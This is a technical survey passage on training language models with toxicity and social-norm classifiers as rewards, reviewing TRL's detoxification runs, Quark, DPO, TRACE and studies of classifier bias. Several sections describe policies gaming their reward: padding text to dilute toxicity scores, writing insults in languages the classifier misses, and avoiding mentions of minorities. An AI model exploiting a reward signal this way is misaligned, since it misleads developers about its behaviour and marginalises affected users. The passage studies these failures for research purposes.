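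Examples from *Plotto* suggest why. In one, a man sets out to prove the innocence of a friend accused of a crime, which is admirable behaviour described in grim vocabulary. In another, a man forges a friend's name to get out of debt, which breaks a norm without any of the abusive language that a toxicity classifier looks for. Some sentences are hard even for a classifier with the right labels. Al Nahian and colleagues mention a boy who says "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry", which combines bad damage with a good apology.

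### The comic classifier reused unchanged

In the text-game study, Al Nahian and colleagues used the comic-trained classifier as a reward with no new labels. They say it was 83% and 85% accurate on other kinds of story without further training, but the original paper's tables show scores that high only after further training.

The agents chose from a fixed list of actions in three small games. Fifty crowd workers wrote descriptions of the actions, and the researchers kept three for each. One type of agent received the game's own reward multiplied by the difference between the classifier's normative and non-normative logits. In a game about a superhero and a bank robbery, this agent mostly took the peaceful route with two of the three sets of descriptions. With the third, it mixed peaceful and violent actions because the classifier had misclassified some of the descriptions. The actions and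 their consequences were the same for all three sets.

The classifier was unreliable on this text. Descriptions of making fun of others averaged 0.32 for normative and 0.20 for non-normative. It also rated annoying one's teammates as normative and walking north as slightly non-normative. The teasing took place in a game about children at a playground, which the researchers had designed to resemble the comic. There were only about a hundred descriptions in total, so one person could have labelled them all in an afternoon and found these errors before any training.

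In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate ModernBERT classifier for each type of misconduct, such as killing or deception, using labelled scenes from text adventure games. The classifiers averaged 88.8% accuracy on games not used in their training. Each time an agent chose an action, the researchers mixed its own probabilities with probabilities derived from a classifier. They didn't use the classifiers' scores to train the agents.

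With equal weight on each, ethical violations fell from 162 to 100, on a scale where an agent acting at random scores 100. The agent's share of the available game points also fell, from 29.7% to 15.6%, while random play earns 12.0%. An earlier method, which used a DeBERTa classifier to penalise harmful actions during training, reached 106 violations and earned 27.7% of the points. Mujtaba and colleagues avoid retraining, but on these averages their agents earned far fewer points than the earlier method's agents and committed only slightly fewer violations.

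### A test to run before training

Peng and colleagues' procedure is easy to copy. The developer samples outputs from the policy, using the prompts planned for training, and has people label them without seeing the classifier's answers. If the classifier agrees with the human labels about 85% of the time, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points with 100 outputs and about 3.5 with 400. The developer should compare the classifier's score with the score for always giving the more common label, and count the errors in each class separately. Phrasing also matters, as the superhero game showed, so it helps to include several wordings of the same behaviour. If the classifier does badly, the developer can retrain it on the labels from the test and draw a fresh sample for the next one.

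A published accuracy figure can't replace this. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a public test of reward models, concludes that high accuracy on such benchmarks is necessary for reinforcement learning to go well but doesn't guarantee it.

One successful test is also not enough, because the policy's writing changes during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) repeats the check throughout training for a reward that estimates whether an answer is correct. It compares the reward with an answer key on all 25,600 answers the policy wrote in each run. The researchers had adjusted the reward beforehand on answers from four other models and then left it fixed, yet its average stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. Social norms have no answer key, so a developer would need people to label a new sample periodically, particularly when the classifier's score is rising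 quickly.

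## Public toxicity classifiers used to make language models less toxic

Ready-made toxicity classifiers are easy to find, unlike classifiers for social norms. Websites need toxicity classifiers to moderate comments, and people have labelled millions of comments for that purpose. The best known is Perspective, a Google service that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Google defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

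Researchers have often used public toxicity classifiers as rewards without changing them, and the resulting models produce text that scores much lower for toxicity. But in most of these experiments, the same classifier supplied the reward and measured the result, so it is hard to tell how much less toxic a reader would find the text.

### Hugging Face's detoxification runs

*Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* is an example in the manual for Hugging Face's TRL training library. It covers GPT-Neo with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J with 6 billion. The reward comes from facebook/roberta-hate-speech-dynabench-r4-target, a RoBERTa classifier that labels text as neutral or toxic.

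The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web, each with a toxicity score from Perspective. Hugging Face kept only prompts that scored above 0.3 and gave the policy 10 to 15 tokens of context. The filter was necessary because language models rarely write toxic text by chance. On a sample of the prompts, four small untrained models had average toxicity scores between 0.008 and 0.020. PPO learns little when almost every continuation earns the same reward, and toxic prompts help because they lead to more toxic continuations.

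Hugging Face tried three rewards: the probability of "neutral", the logarithm of the toxicity score, and the raw logit for "neutral". Training was smoothest with the raw logit, probably because it doesn't flatten out for clearly neutral text the way the probability does.

For the test, each model generated a 30-token continuation of each of 400 toxic comments from another dataset, wiki_toxic. The approximate intervals in the last column are based on the standard deviations of the scores, which were between 0.21 and 0.32.

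| | Mean toxicity before | Mean toxicity after | Fall | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.163 | 0.115 | 0.048 | 0.010 to 0.086 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.188 | 0.092 | 0.097 | 0.059 to 0.134 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.170 | 0.151 | 0.019 | −0.022 to 0.059 |

The 2.7-billion-parameter model's score clearly fell, by about half. The smallest model's score probably fell too, but the result for GPT-J is compatible with no change. Hugging Face froze some of GPT-J's layers to save memory, and suggests that training more layers or using larger batches might have helped. It published only its best models, so a typical run might do worse than the ones in the table.

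### Which classifier measured the fall

Hugging Face measured toxicity with a metric from Evaluate, another of its libraries. According to the *Measurement Card for Toxicity*, the metric's default classifier is the same RoBERTa that supplied the reward. If Hugging Face used the default, the table shows only how well each policy scored on its own reward model.

The surviving evaluation script, however, points to a different classifier. younesbelkada (2023), in *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models*, used the same test set, the same 400 samples and the same 30 new tokens, but loaded DaNLP/da-electra-hatespeech-detection. In Hugging Face's code for the metric, naming a model replaces the default. alexandrainst's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection* describes a classifier that detects whether a Danish text is offensive, but the three policies generated English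 text.

The choice was probably an accident. The metric's documentation uses the Danish model to show how to load a custom classifier, and ybelkada, in *The example script seems to not work*, had reported that this very example crashed. The same documentation scores two English sentences with both classifiers:

| | RoBERTa used for the reward | Danish classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "she went to the library" | 0.0002 | 0.0176 |
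| "he is a douchebag" | 0.8564 | 0.0203 |

The Danish classifier barely distinguishes the insult from the harmless sentence. If the script produced the published table, the test was independent of the reward but measured toxicity in English poorly. If the default metric produced it, the test used the same classifier as the reward. Either way, the table is weak evidence that people would find the trained models less toxic. The detoxified models are public, so anyone could check by generating new continuations and having people read them.

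According to the measurement card, "hate" in this RoBERTa means abuse aimed at a group's characteristics, such as religion or gender. That is narrower than Perspective's definition, which was used to choose the training prompts. But the RoBERTa gave a high score to an insult that targets no group, so at least some ordinary insults lowered the reward too.

### Why the reward model is a poor judge of its own policy

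Suppose that before training, a policy writes 100 toxic replies in every 1,000. The classifier catches 80 and misses 20, perhaps because those are sarcastic. Training then cuts the toxic replies it catches to 20, but those it misses grow to 50 because the classifier doesn't penalize sarcasm. By the classifier's count, toxic replies fall 75%, from 80 to 20. A person who read all the replies would find that they fell only 30%, from 100 to 70.

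The classifier can also wrongly flag harmless remarks on some subject. The policy then learns to avoid that subject, and its measured toxicity falls as a result.

Testing on new prompts shows whether the policy behaves the same way on text it wasn't trained on, but the classifier still makes the same mistakes. A second classifier helps if its mistakes are different, which is less likely if both were trained on the same comments.

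Human readers are the best check, but they need to read many outputs because toxic ones are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of toxic outputs from 3% to 1%, a developer needs people to label about 770 outputs from each model. A developer with a smaller budget could use prompts that provoke more toxic text, but the result would apply only to such prompts.

The reward model's score is still useful for finding failed runs. If a policy hasn't improved even on the score it was trained to raise, there is no reason to pay people to read its output.

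### A reward after every sentence

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used Perspective unchanged to train GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They tested whether the model would learn faster if it received a reward after each sentence instead of one at the end.

Write P(y) for Perspective's score of the whole response y. The whole-text reward, which arrives at the last token, is

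r = 1 − P(y)

The sentence-level reward for sentence j is the toxicity before the sentence minus the toxicity after it:

r_j = P(sentences 1 to j − 1) − P(sentences 1 to j)

For example, a policy might generate the text "The council met on Tuesday. Its members are idiots. The next meeting is in May." The rewards below are based on invented scores and a score of 0 for the empty text.

| | Perspective's score so far | Reward for the sentence |
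|---|---|---|
| After the first sentence | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| After the second sentence | 0.60 | −0.50 |
| After the third sentence | 0.45 | +0.15 |

The whole-text reward is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, which marks the response as mediocre but doesn't identify the sentence that lowered the score. The sentence-level rewards put most of the penalty on the insult. The third sentence gets a small bonus only because it dilutes the insult, so this scheme rewards padding. The whole-text reward encourages padding equally, since it would have been 0.40 without the third sentence.

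The sentence rewards add up to −0.45. Each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is always the score of the empty text minus P(y). If later rewards aren't discounted, the two schemes therefore differ by a constant and have the same best policy. The sentence-level reward only helps PPO find that policy sooner.

Wu and colleagues averaged their results over three runs. They measured toxicity by taking the highest Perspective score among four continuations of each prompt, then averaging over all prompts. Perplexity, used as a rough measure of fluency, is low when a larger model, GPT-2 XL, gives the text a high probability. Diversity is the number of different two-word or three-word sequences divided by the length of the text.

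| | Toxicity | Perplexity | Diversity (two-word / three-word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-2 | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.947 / 0.931 |
| Whole-text reward | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.943 / 0.926 |
| Sentence-level reward | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.949 / 0.932 |

The whole-text reward cut toxicity by 32% and the sentence-level reward by 58%. Toxicity also fell much faster per training step with the sentence-level reward. Perplexity and diversity hardly changed, so it is unlikely that the policy had just learned to write strange text that Perspective happens to score as non-toxic.

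This is good evidence that sentence-level rewards optimise a given classifier's score more efficiently. It is weaker evidence that they reduce toxicity as people perceive it, because Perspective provided both the reward and the test scores. Wu and colleagues used human judges in their question-answering experiment but not in this one.

The method needs no new labels, because the existing classifier scores the text as the language model generates it. It calls the classifier once per sentence. This takes little compute with a small encoder on the developer's own machine, but a service like Perspective limits how many requests a user can make.

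### Quark: sorting the outputs instead of weighting them

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) also trained GPT-2 Large on Perspective's scores, but replaced PPO with a method more like ordinary language-model training. The model first writes continuations for 85,000 training prompts. Perspective scores them, and Quark sorts them by score into five groups of equal size. Each group has its own marker token, from r₁ for the most toxic to r₅ for the least toxic.

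The model then learns to predict each continuation in the pool from its prompt and its group's marker, and so learns what text in each group looks like. For the next round, the model generates new continuations with r₅ in front of each prompt, and these join the pool. After training, users also put r₅ in front of their prompts.

The objective is to maximise

average of [ log p(y | x, r_k) − β · Σ KL( p₀ ‖ p ) ]

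where p is the model in training, p₀ is the starting model, and the sum runs over the tokens of the continuation. The average gives each of the five groups equal weight, and β is 0.05. Unlike in PPO's usual penalty, the starting model comes first in the divergence, so the penalty is greatest when the trained model gives up words that the starting model would often have used.

Quark has no learned value function, so it needs less memory than PPO. Like DPO and best-of-n, it uses only the order of the scores. As a side effect, the model learns to write toxic text whenever the marker r₁ comes first, so Lu and colleagues suggest deleting r₁'s vector before releasing the model.

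Training on the toxic groups as well as the best one helped keep the text fluent and varied. When the researchers trained only on the best group, toxicity on their validation prompts fell from 0.194 to 0.115, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the diversity of two-word sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.43. A developer who looked only at toxicity would have chosen this version because it had the best Perspective score, even though it wrote the most repetitive text.

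On the main test, the researchers generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts and took the highest toxicity score for each prompt. These scores averaged 0.196 for Quark and 0.218 for PPO, against 0.527 for the original model without either method. On creative writing prompts, which neither method had trained on, the averages were 0.193 for Quark and 0.234 for PPO. Both methods used Perspective's scores as the reward, and the tests used Perspective's scores too.

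### What people noticed

Lu and colleagues also asked people to compare Quark's outputs with those of other models. On the original kind of prompt, the raters judged Quark's text less toxic than text from the model before Quark training in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%, and presumably saw no difference in the rest. The human ratings and Perspective's scores therefore both showed a drop in toxicity.

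The human ratings didn't confirm the size of the drop in toxicity or the ranking of the trained models. When people compared Quark with PPO on toxicity, each won 12% of the time. The result was the same when they compared Quark with a GPT-2 that earlier researchers had trained further on non-toxic text. Yet Perspective had flagged at least one of 25 continuations for 36% of that model's prompts and only 3.5% of Quark's. According to the paper's text, people rated Quark less toxic than every alternative, but its figures don't support this for PPO or the further-trained GPT-2 on the original kind of prompt. On the creative-writing prompts, people did prefer Quark to both.

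Part of the explanation may be that toxic text was rare to begin with. For 52% of prompts, Perspective classified at least one of the untrained model's 25 continuations as toxic. If all prompts were equally risky, that would mean only about 3% of continuations were toxic. Someone comparing one continuation from each model would usually see two harmless texts, even if one model was much safer.

The paper's sentiment experiment supports this explanation. It used an off-the-shelf DistilBERT sentiment classifier as the reward to steer text away from negative sentiment. People found Quark's text more positive than the untrained model's in 58% of comparisons and less positive in 4%. A change in sentiment affects nearly every text, so readers notice it easily.

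Lowering Perspective's score this far didn't make the writing noticeably less fluent to readers. They rated Quark's continuations more fluent than the untrained model's in 26% of comparisons and less fluent in 19%.

### A comparison assembled from several papers

*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares PPO, Quark and DPO on GPT-2 Large in one table. These results come from *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025), where the DPO results were new and the PPO and Quark figures were copied from Lu and colleagues. The first row below, which the later papers omit, gives Lu and colleagues' own results for the untrained model.

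| | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity (two-word / three-word) | Source of the reward | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, in Lu and colleagues | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 | 0.85 / 0.85 | none | Perspective |
| Untrained, in Weng and colleagues | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.57 | 0.87 / 0.86 | none | Perspective |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 0.80 / 0.84 | Perspective | Perspective |
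| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 0.80 / 0.84 | Perspective | Perspective |
| DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.59 | 0.76 / 0.78 | preference pairs, labeller not stated | Perspective |

The table's two untrained rows describe the same model, but their toxicity scores differ by more than the trained methods' scores do, so it is better to compare each method with the baseline in its own paper. Quark cut toxicity by 63% and PPO by 59% from the earlier baseline, while DPO cut it by 53% from the later one. DPO therefore had the smallest reduction, although it looks best in the table.

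Changes to Perspective probably account for some of the gap between the baselines. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored old texts and found that newer versions of Perspective usually gave lower scores. Even the percentage reductions aren't safe to compare, because Lu and colleagues took their baseline toxicity score from a 2021 paper and scored their own models in 2022. The fairest comparison in the table is between PPO and Quark, which the same researchers trained and tested with the same reward. Quark did slightly better on Perspective's score.

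The perplexity figures have a similar problem. Weng and colleagues cross out the low perplexities of PPO, Quark and DPO because text that is less diverse and more predictable than the untrained model's is often repetitive. But the PPO and Quark perplexities are low only against Weng and colleagues' figure of 25.57 for the untrained model. They are above the 11.31 that Lu and colleagues reported for it. Perplexity is calculated without Perspective, so changes to that service can't explain the difference between the two baselines. The two groups must have generated the text or calculated perplexity differently.

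The warning is better supported for DPO, which Weng and colleagues ran themselves. After DPO, the model's two-word diversity fell from 0.87 to 0.76, and the entropy of its continuations, a measure of how varied its answers to one prompt are, fell from 52.1 to 39.5. The model wrote a narrower range of text as its toxicity fell, and this narrowing may account for part of the reduction.

### Newer models and newer methods

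Weng and colleagues also ran DPO on Gemma-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Average maximum toxicity fell from 0.359 to 0.222, and two-word diversity fell from 0.86 to 0.74. This time they also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge. On a scale of 1 to 5, it rated the original model 4.39 for lack of toxicity and the DPO model 4.65. It also rated the DPO model slightly more fluent and slightly less diverse. An LLM judge makes errors too, but this one wasn't used in training, so its ratings add more evidence than another Perspective score would.

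Their own method, TRACE, doesn't train the policy. Each time the model picks a token, TRACE multiplies two numbers:

new probability of a token ∝ (model's probability of the token) × (chance that the finished text will be non-toxic)

The second number requires an average over every way the text could continue. That is impossible to compute for GPT-2, so Weng and colleagues trained a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text, to imitate it. The calculation also requires a very simple classifier, so theirs gives each token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights together.

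They fitted these weights to Perspective's scores in about ten seconds. The classifier matched Perspective far less closely than a neural network did, because toxicity depends on how words combine. Even so, the stronger version of TRACE reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.163 on GPT-2 Large, lower than DPO's 0.180. Its two-word diversity was 0.85. Yidou-Weng and colleagues reduced the toxicity to 0.152 with a better imitation of the language model. Preparing the original hidden Markov model took about 20 hours on one graphics card, and the two methods slow generation by 10% and 14%.

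A classifier with one weight per token was enough to achieve a low Perspective score, provided the method could look ahead. But here too, the classifier was trained on scores from Perspective, which was also used to evaluate the result.

Other recent work also moves away from training on a classifier's score. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt. It uses a toxicity scorer to estimate which small changes would make the continuation less toxic, then applies a few of them. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the attention heads (the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens) that cause toxic output, then steers them during generation or uses them to guide further training. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) relies on the language model's own ability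 to recognise toxic text and uses Perspective to measure the result.

The evidence for toxicity classifiers as training rewards comes mostly from GPT-2 and other models of its generation, which had no training as assistants. The improvement in GPT-J, the largest of these models, was too small to distinguish from chance. A current assistant probably writes even fewer insults in response to ordinary prompts, so nearly every reply would get the same reward. A developer using this method would therefore need prompts that provoke toxic replies.

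## Errors, bias and changes in toxicity classifiers used as rewards

Toxicity classifiers give high scores to some harmless text, and a language model trained on those scores learns to avoid writing it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from early tests by Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, in which the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic just because it named an identity. A mistake like this might hide one comment on a website, but in training it can change what the language model writes for all its users.

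### How a false alarm becomes a habit

Suppose a policy writes harmless stories about couples, and 5% of the couples are gay. A classifier gives those stories a toxicity score of 0.6 and all the others 0.1. If the reward is 1 minus the score, stories about gay couples get 0.5 less reward. The best policy multiplies each story's starting probability by exp(r/β), so with β at 0.1, training divides the odds of a gay couple by e^5, or about 148. Their share falls from 5% to about 0.04%. The average toxicity score also falls, from 0.125 to 0.10, which looks like progress although none of the stories was toxic.

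Errors that share a word, a subject or a dialect do more harm than errors scattered over unrelated texts, because the policy can't learn a general rule from scattered errors.

The policy can also learn to produce abuse that the classifier misses. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, so a multilingual policy would lose far less reward for the Hindi insult. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found that Perspective scores German text as more toxic than text in other languages. A policy free to choose its language could raise its reward by avoiding German.

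Many of these errors start in the labels. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two causes. Much online abuse targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in toxic comments. Many crowd workers also don't know African-American English and mislabel it as toxic. A classifier can then predict the labels fairly well by reacting to these words or to the dialect. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) reports that classifiers still penalise neutral and even anti-racist text for mentioning a group.

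### Lower scores and more false alarms

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper, compared toxicity scores with human judgements. The researchers made a 1.4-billion-parameter language model less toxic without reinforcement learning. One method was to delete every training document that Perspective scored above a threshold and train a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.

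Another method filtered the model's output. The model wrote up to four continuations, and the researchers kept the first one that a BERT classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none passed. This is best-of-n with n = 4 and an early stop. They trained the classifier on Civil Comments, a large public set of labelled online comments, so that Perspective would not both filter the text and grade it.

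The table gives the share of prompts for which Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations above 0.5.

| | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87% | 44% |
| Model trained on the strictly filtered documents | 41% | 17% |
| Original model with the BERT filter | 31% | 5% |
| Both methods | 8% | 1% |

Human raters also found that toxicity had fallen. At least three people judged each of 300 continuations per method, and methods with lower average Perspective scores mostly had lower human toxicity ratings. But the raters' judgments increasingly differed from Perspective's scores for continuations scored above 0.75, and after the strongest interventions, most of the texts Perspective marked as likely toxic were false positives. Among continuations from the strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

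Some increase in false alarms was inevitable because, as with the social-norms classifier, a larger share of flags are wrong when real cases are rare. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a dataset that was half toxic. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean a 22% chance in text that is 3% toxic and an 8% chance in text that is 1% toxic. Rarity alone doesn't explain why one word appeared so often.

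Welbl and colleagues point out that stopping generation after a fixed number of tokens can cut a word short and leave something like "ass" at the end, which a classifier may score as toxic. A developer who trains on short outputs can avoid this error by removing any unfinished sentence before scoring.

### What the models lost

Welbl and colleagues also measured how well the filtered models predicted human-written text. Strict filtering raised the loss to about that of a model less than a third the size, with 417 million parameters. The loss rose more for text about women than for text about men, although the original model had predicted both almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Among the ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it.

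The original model predicted tweets in African-American English less well than tweets in white-aligned English, with losses of 5.53 and 4.77, and filtering widened the gap. When the researchers used such tweets as prompts for the filtered model, Perspective classified a continuation as toxic for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the others. Human raters gave the two sets average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, and the researchers inferred from this that Perspective had exaggerated the difference.

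That conclusion is weakly supported. If all prompts were equally risky, 22% and 14% over 25 continuations would correspond to about 1.0% and 0.6% of single continuations. The raters saw 100 continuations per dialect, far too few to detect a gap that small.

Average loss can also miss serious damage. Suppose a filter keeps each text x with a probability a(x) that is never below ε. If p(x) is the original model's probability for the text and A is the overall share of texts kept, the filtered model's probability is

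p(x) · a(x) / A

Because A is at most 1, this is at least ε · p(x), so for a text of n tokens the loss per token rises by at most −ln(ε)/n. With ε at 0.01 and a text of 100 tokens, the limit is 0.046, which is small compared with a loss of 2.4. But the same filter could make text about women nearly 100 times rarer. Welbl and colleagues prove this limit for filters, and the best policy in reinforcement learning has the same form, with exp(r/β) in place of a(x). A developer therefore can't rule out this kind of bias because perplexity has barely changed.

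### The cost for dialect and identity

Xu and colleagues ran similar tests on GPT-2 medium with four methods. They trained it further on non-toxic comments, used PPLM to steer its internal vectors with a toxicity classifier, used GeDi to combine its predictions with those of a second language model, and chose the least toxic of ten outputs. All four methods relied on labels from Civil Comments.

"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African-American English and on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, which kept the meaning but changed the dialect. PPLM, a detoxification method, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on a separate set of harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American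 English as on white-aligned English. With the strongest setting of GeDi, another detoxification method, it was almost 400 times as high.

Crowd workers compared the models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods produced less toxic text than plain GPT-2, but they did worse on African-American English prompts than on white-aligned ones in fluency, style and keeping to the topic. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations on topic only half as often for the African-American English prompts. The size of these differences is uncertain because there were so few prompts, but the differences fit the perplexity results.

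Overall quality may have fallen partly because the methods were trained on news-site comments and tested on tweets. That mismatch can't easily explain why quality fell so much more for one dialect than the other on matched tweets. Xu and colleagues conclude that the biased labels are the cause, because methods that work in quite different ways all produced the same pattern. They warn that speakers of the more affected dialect may have to change how they write to get good answers.

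### A BERT reward model trained to reduce false alarms

In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) tried to correct the problem in the reward model itself. They trained a custom BERT classifier with 110 million parameters and six heads. One head separates toxic from non-toxic comments, and another identifies kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults. The other four identify the gender, religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation that a comment mentions. These four heads are meant to make the classifier less likely to confuse identities with toxicity.

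The labels came from a public Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, so this custom classifier needed no new labelling. The toxicity head was trained on 144,334 comments that at least half of the raters had called toxic and 1,264,764 that none had. Faal and colleagues left out the ambiguous 22% in between. About 405,000 comments also had identity labels. The classifier was trained on the five harder tasks for two passes, then on all six for three more.

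The total loss simply adds up the six tasks' losses:

loss = L(toxicity) + L(kind of toxicity) + L(gender) + L(religion) + L(ethnicity) + L(orientation)

This sum doesn't prevent the toxicity head from using the identity information. The extra tasks might even make that information easier to use, so only a test can show whether they reduce bias.

The policy was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and it wrote up to 20 tokens after each prompt. The reward was the toxicity head's score, positive for non-toxic text and negative for toxic text, minus the usual KL penalty. The software adjusted the penalty's coefficient, β, after each batch, as in the 2019 experiment on cheerful fiction, but aimed for a KL divergence of 18 instead of 10. Over 20 tokens, a divergence of 18 allows the policy to give each token it writes about 2.5 times its original probability on average.

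In place of PPO's learned value function, Faal and colleagues used the reward for the continuation that picks the most probable token at every step. The advantage is

A = R(sampled continuation) − R(most probable continuation)

so a sampled continuation becomes more likely if it earns a higher reward than the policy's default answer to the same prompt. Training used 150,000 or 200,000 continuations, since the paper gives both figures.

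The researchers tested the policy on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts, with 20 continuations each. They took the highest Perspective score among each prompt's continuations and averaged these scores across prompts.

| | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-2 | 0.642 | 0.357 |
| GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic text | 0.487 | 0.287 |
| PPLM | 0.606 | 0.426 |
| DExperts (steering with toxic and non-toxic language models) | 0.684 | 0.343 |
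| PPO with the six-task reward model | 0.174 | 0.118 |

The drop is large, but the comparison with PPLM and DExperts is weak evidence for PPO because both methods were probably set up poorly here. Each made GPT-2 worse on one kind of prompt, whereas in earlier results that Welbl and colleagues quote, PPLM cut the score on non-toxic prompts from 0.51 to 0.32. Further training on non-toxic text is a more convincing baseline, and PPO beat it easily.

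### Did the six tasks reduce bias?

Faal and colleagues also used prompts from Wikipedia sentences about particular groups. The toxicity columns below give the share of prompts with at least one continuation that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more.

| Subject of the prompt | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52.5% | 2.2% | 71.2 | 77.7 |
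| Men | 43.4% | 2.0% | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| European Americans | 37.4% | 1.8% | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| African Americans | 44.7% | 1.8% | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| Asian Americans | 37.5% | 3.4% | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 43.0% | 2.0% | 81.1 | 74.2 |
| Religions | 45.3% | 2.0% | 71.2 | 95.1 |

Toxicity fell for every group, and the gap between African and European Americans disappeared. Asian Americans ended with the highest toxicity rate after starting close to the lowest. Perplexity stayed about the same except on religion, where it rose by a third.

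Perspective was not the reward model, so this test was more independent than those in which the reward model also scored the results. But Jigsaw supplied both Perspective and the reward model's training labels, so the two classifiers probably share some errors. No human raters checked the results. A policy that stopped mentioning minorities would also get low toxicity scores, particularly from a classifier that rates such mentions as more toxic than they are. The perplexity figures cover only the policy's own text, so they don't show whether it still predicts human writing about these groups well, which Welbl and colleagues and Xu and colleagues had measured.

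The paper tests the six tasks directly by comparing its classifier with a BERT trained only to detect toxicity. With the six tasks, precision (the share of flagged comments that are toxic) rose from 0.83 to 0.89, and recall (the share of toxic comments flagged) rose from 0.71 to 0.90. For every 1,000 toxic comments, that works out to about 114 false alarms instead of 144, and 99 missed toxic comments instead of 289, so most of the improvement came from catching more toxic comments. Faal and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining false alarms involved identity terms.

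The experiment also did not include a policy trained on the single-task classifier. It shows that a small custom encoder used as a reward can greatly reduce Perspective's scores, but no independent measure confirmed that the extra tasks made the policy fairer. Testing this would require training one policy on each classifier, counting how often each policy writes about the groups, and having people judge the text.

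### Bias in other custom reward models

*BiasGRPO* (2026) trains a RoBERTa reward model to score social bias directly, using labels from large language models. To choose a reward model, the researchers measured how well each candidate's ranking of 1,000 texts matched Perspective's scores for attacks on identity. Two ready-made bias classifiers showed almost no agreement (correlations of 0.09 and −0.14), and the custom model matched best. But a model that reacted to every mention of a minority might also match Perspective well. The paper acknowledges a risk of circularity and inherited bias.

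Larger reward models have similar problems. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 popular reward models, most with 7 billion parameters or more, on preference pairs before and after automatic translation into African-American English. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, a statistically significant drop for 12 of the 17. One model preferred a refusal when a prompt in standard English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred the answer that gave a PIN when the prompt was in African-American English.

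All 17 models also gave the translated responses lower scores. But on tweets and speech by real speakers of the dialect, six models significantly favoured the standard English version and nine favoured the original. The stilted automatic translations may therefore explain part of the first result. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading models favour stereotypes about gender and profession but oppose those about race and religion, so their average bias is near zero and a developer needs to check each category separately.

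Before training, the developer can take harmless outputs from the policy, swap the identity term or the dialect, and compare the rewards. With β at 0.05, a reward gap as small as 0.2 changes the odds of one version over the other by a factor of 55. After training, the developer can use the same prompts to check how often the policy mentions each group.

### A reward that changes without notice

Perspective became popular because it was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages, and because its model was trained on 38 million records, far more than most research groups could label. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for toxicity detection, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion and 29 to filter training text, and the other 18 were critiques. This wide use gave researchers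 a common measure of toxicity. In tests on real-world hate speech, Perspective did poorly, but better than academic models. Jigsaw published much of the evidence of Perspective's bias, which few companies do for their own products, so the long list of known faults doesn't mean that closed competitors are better.

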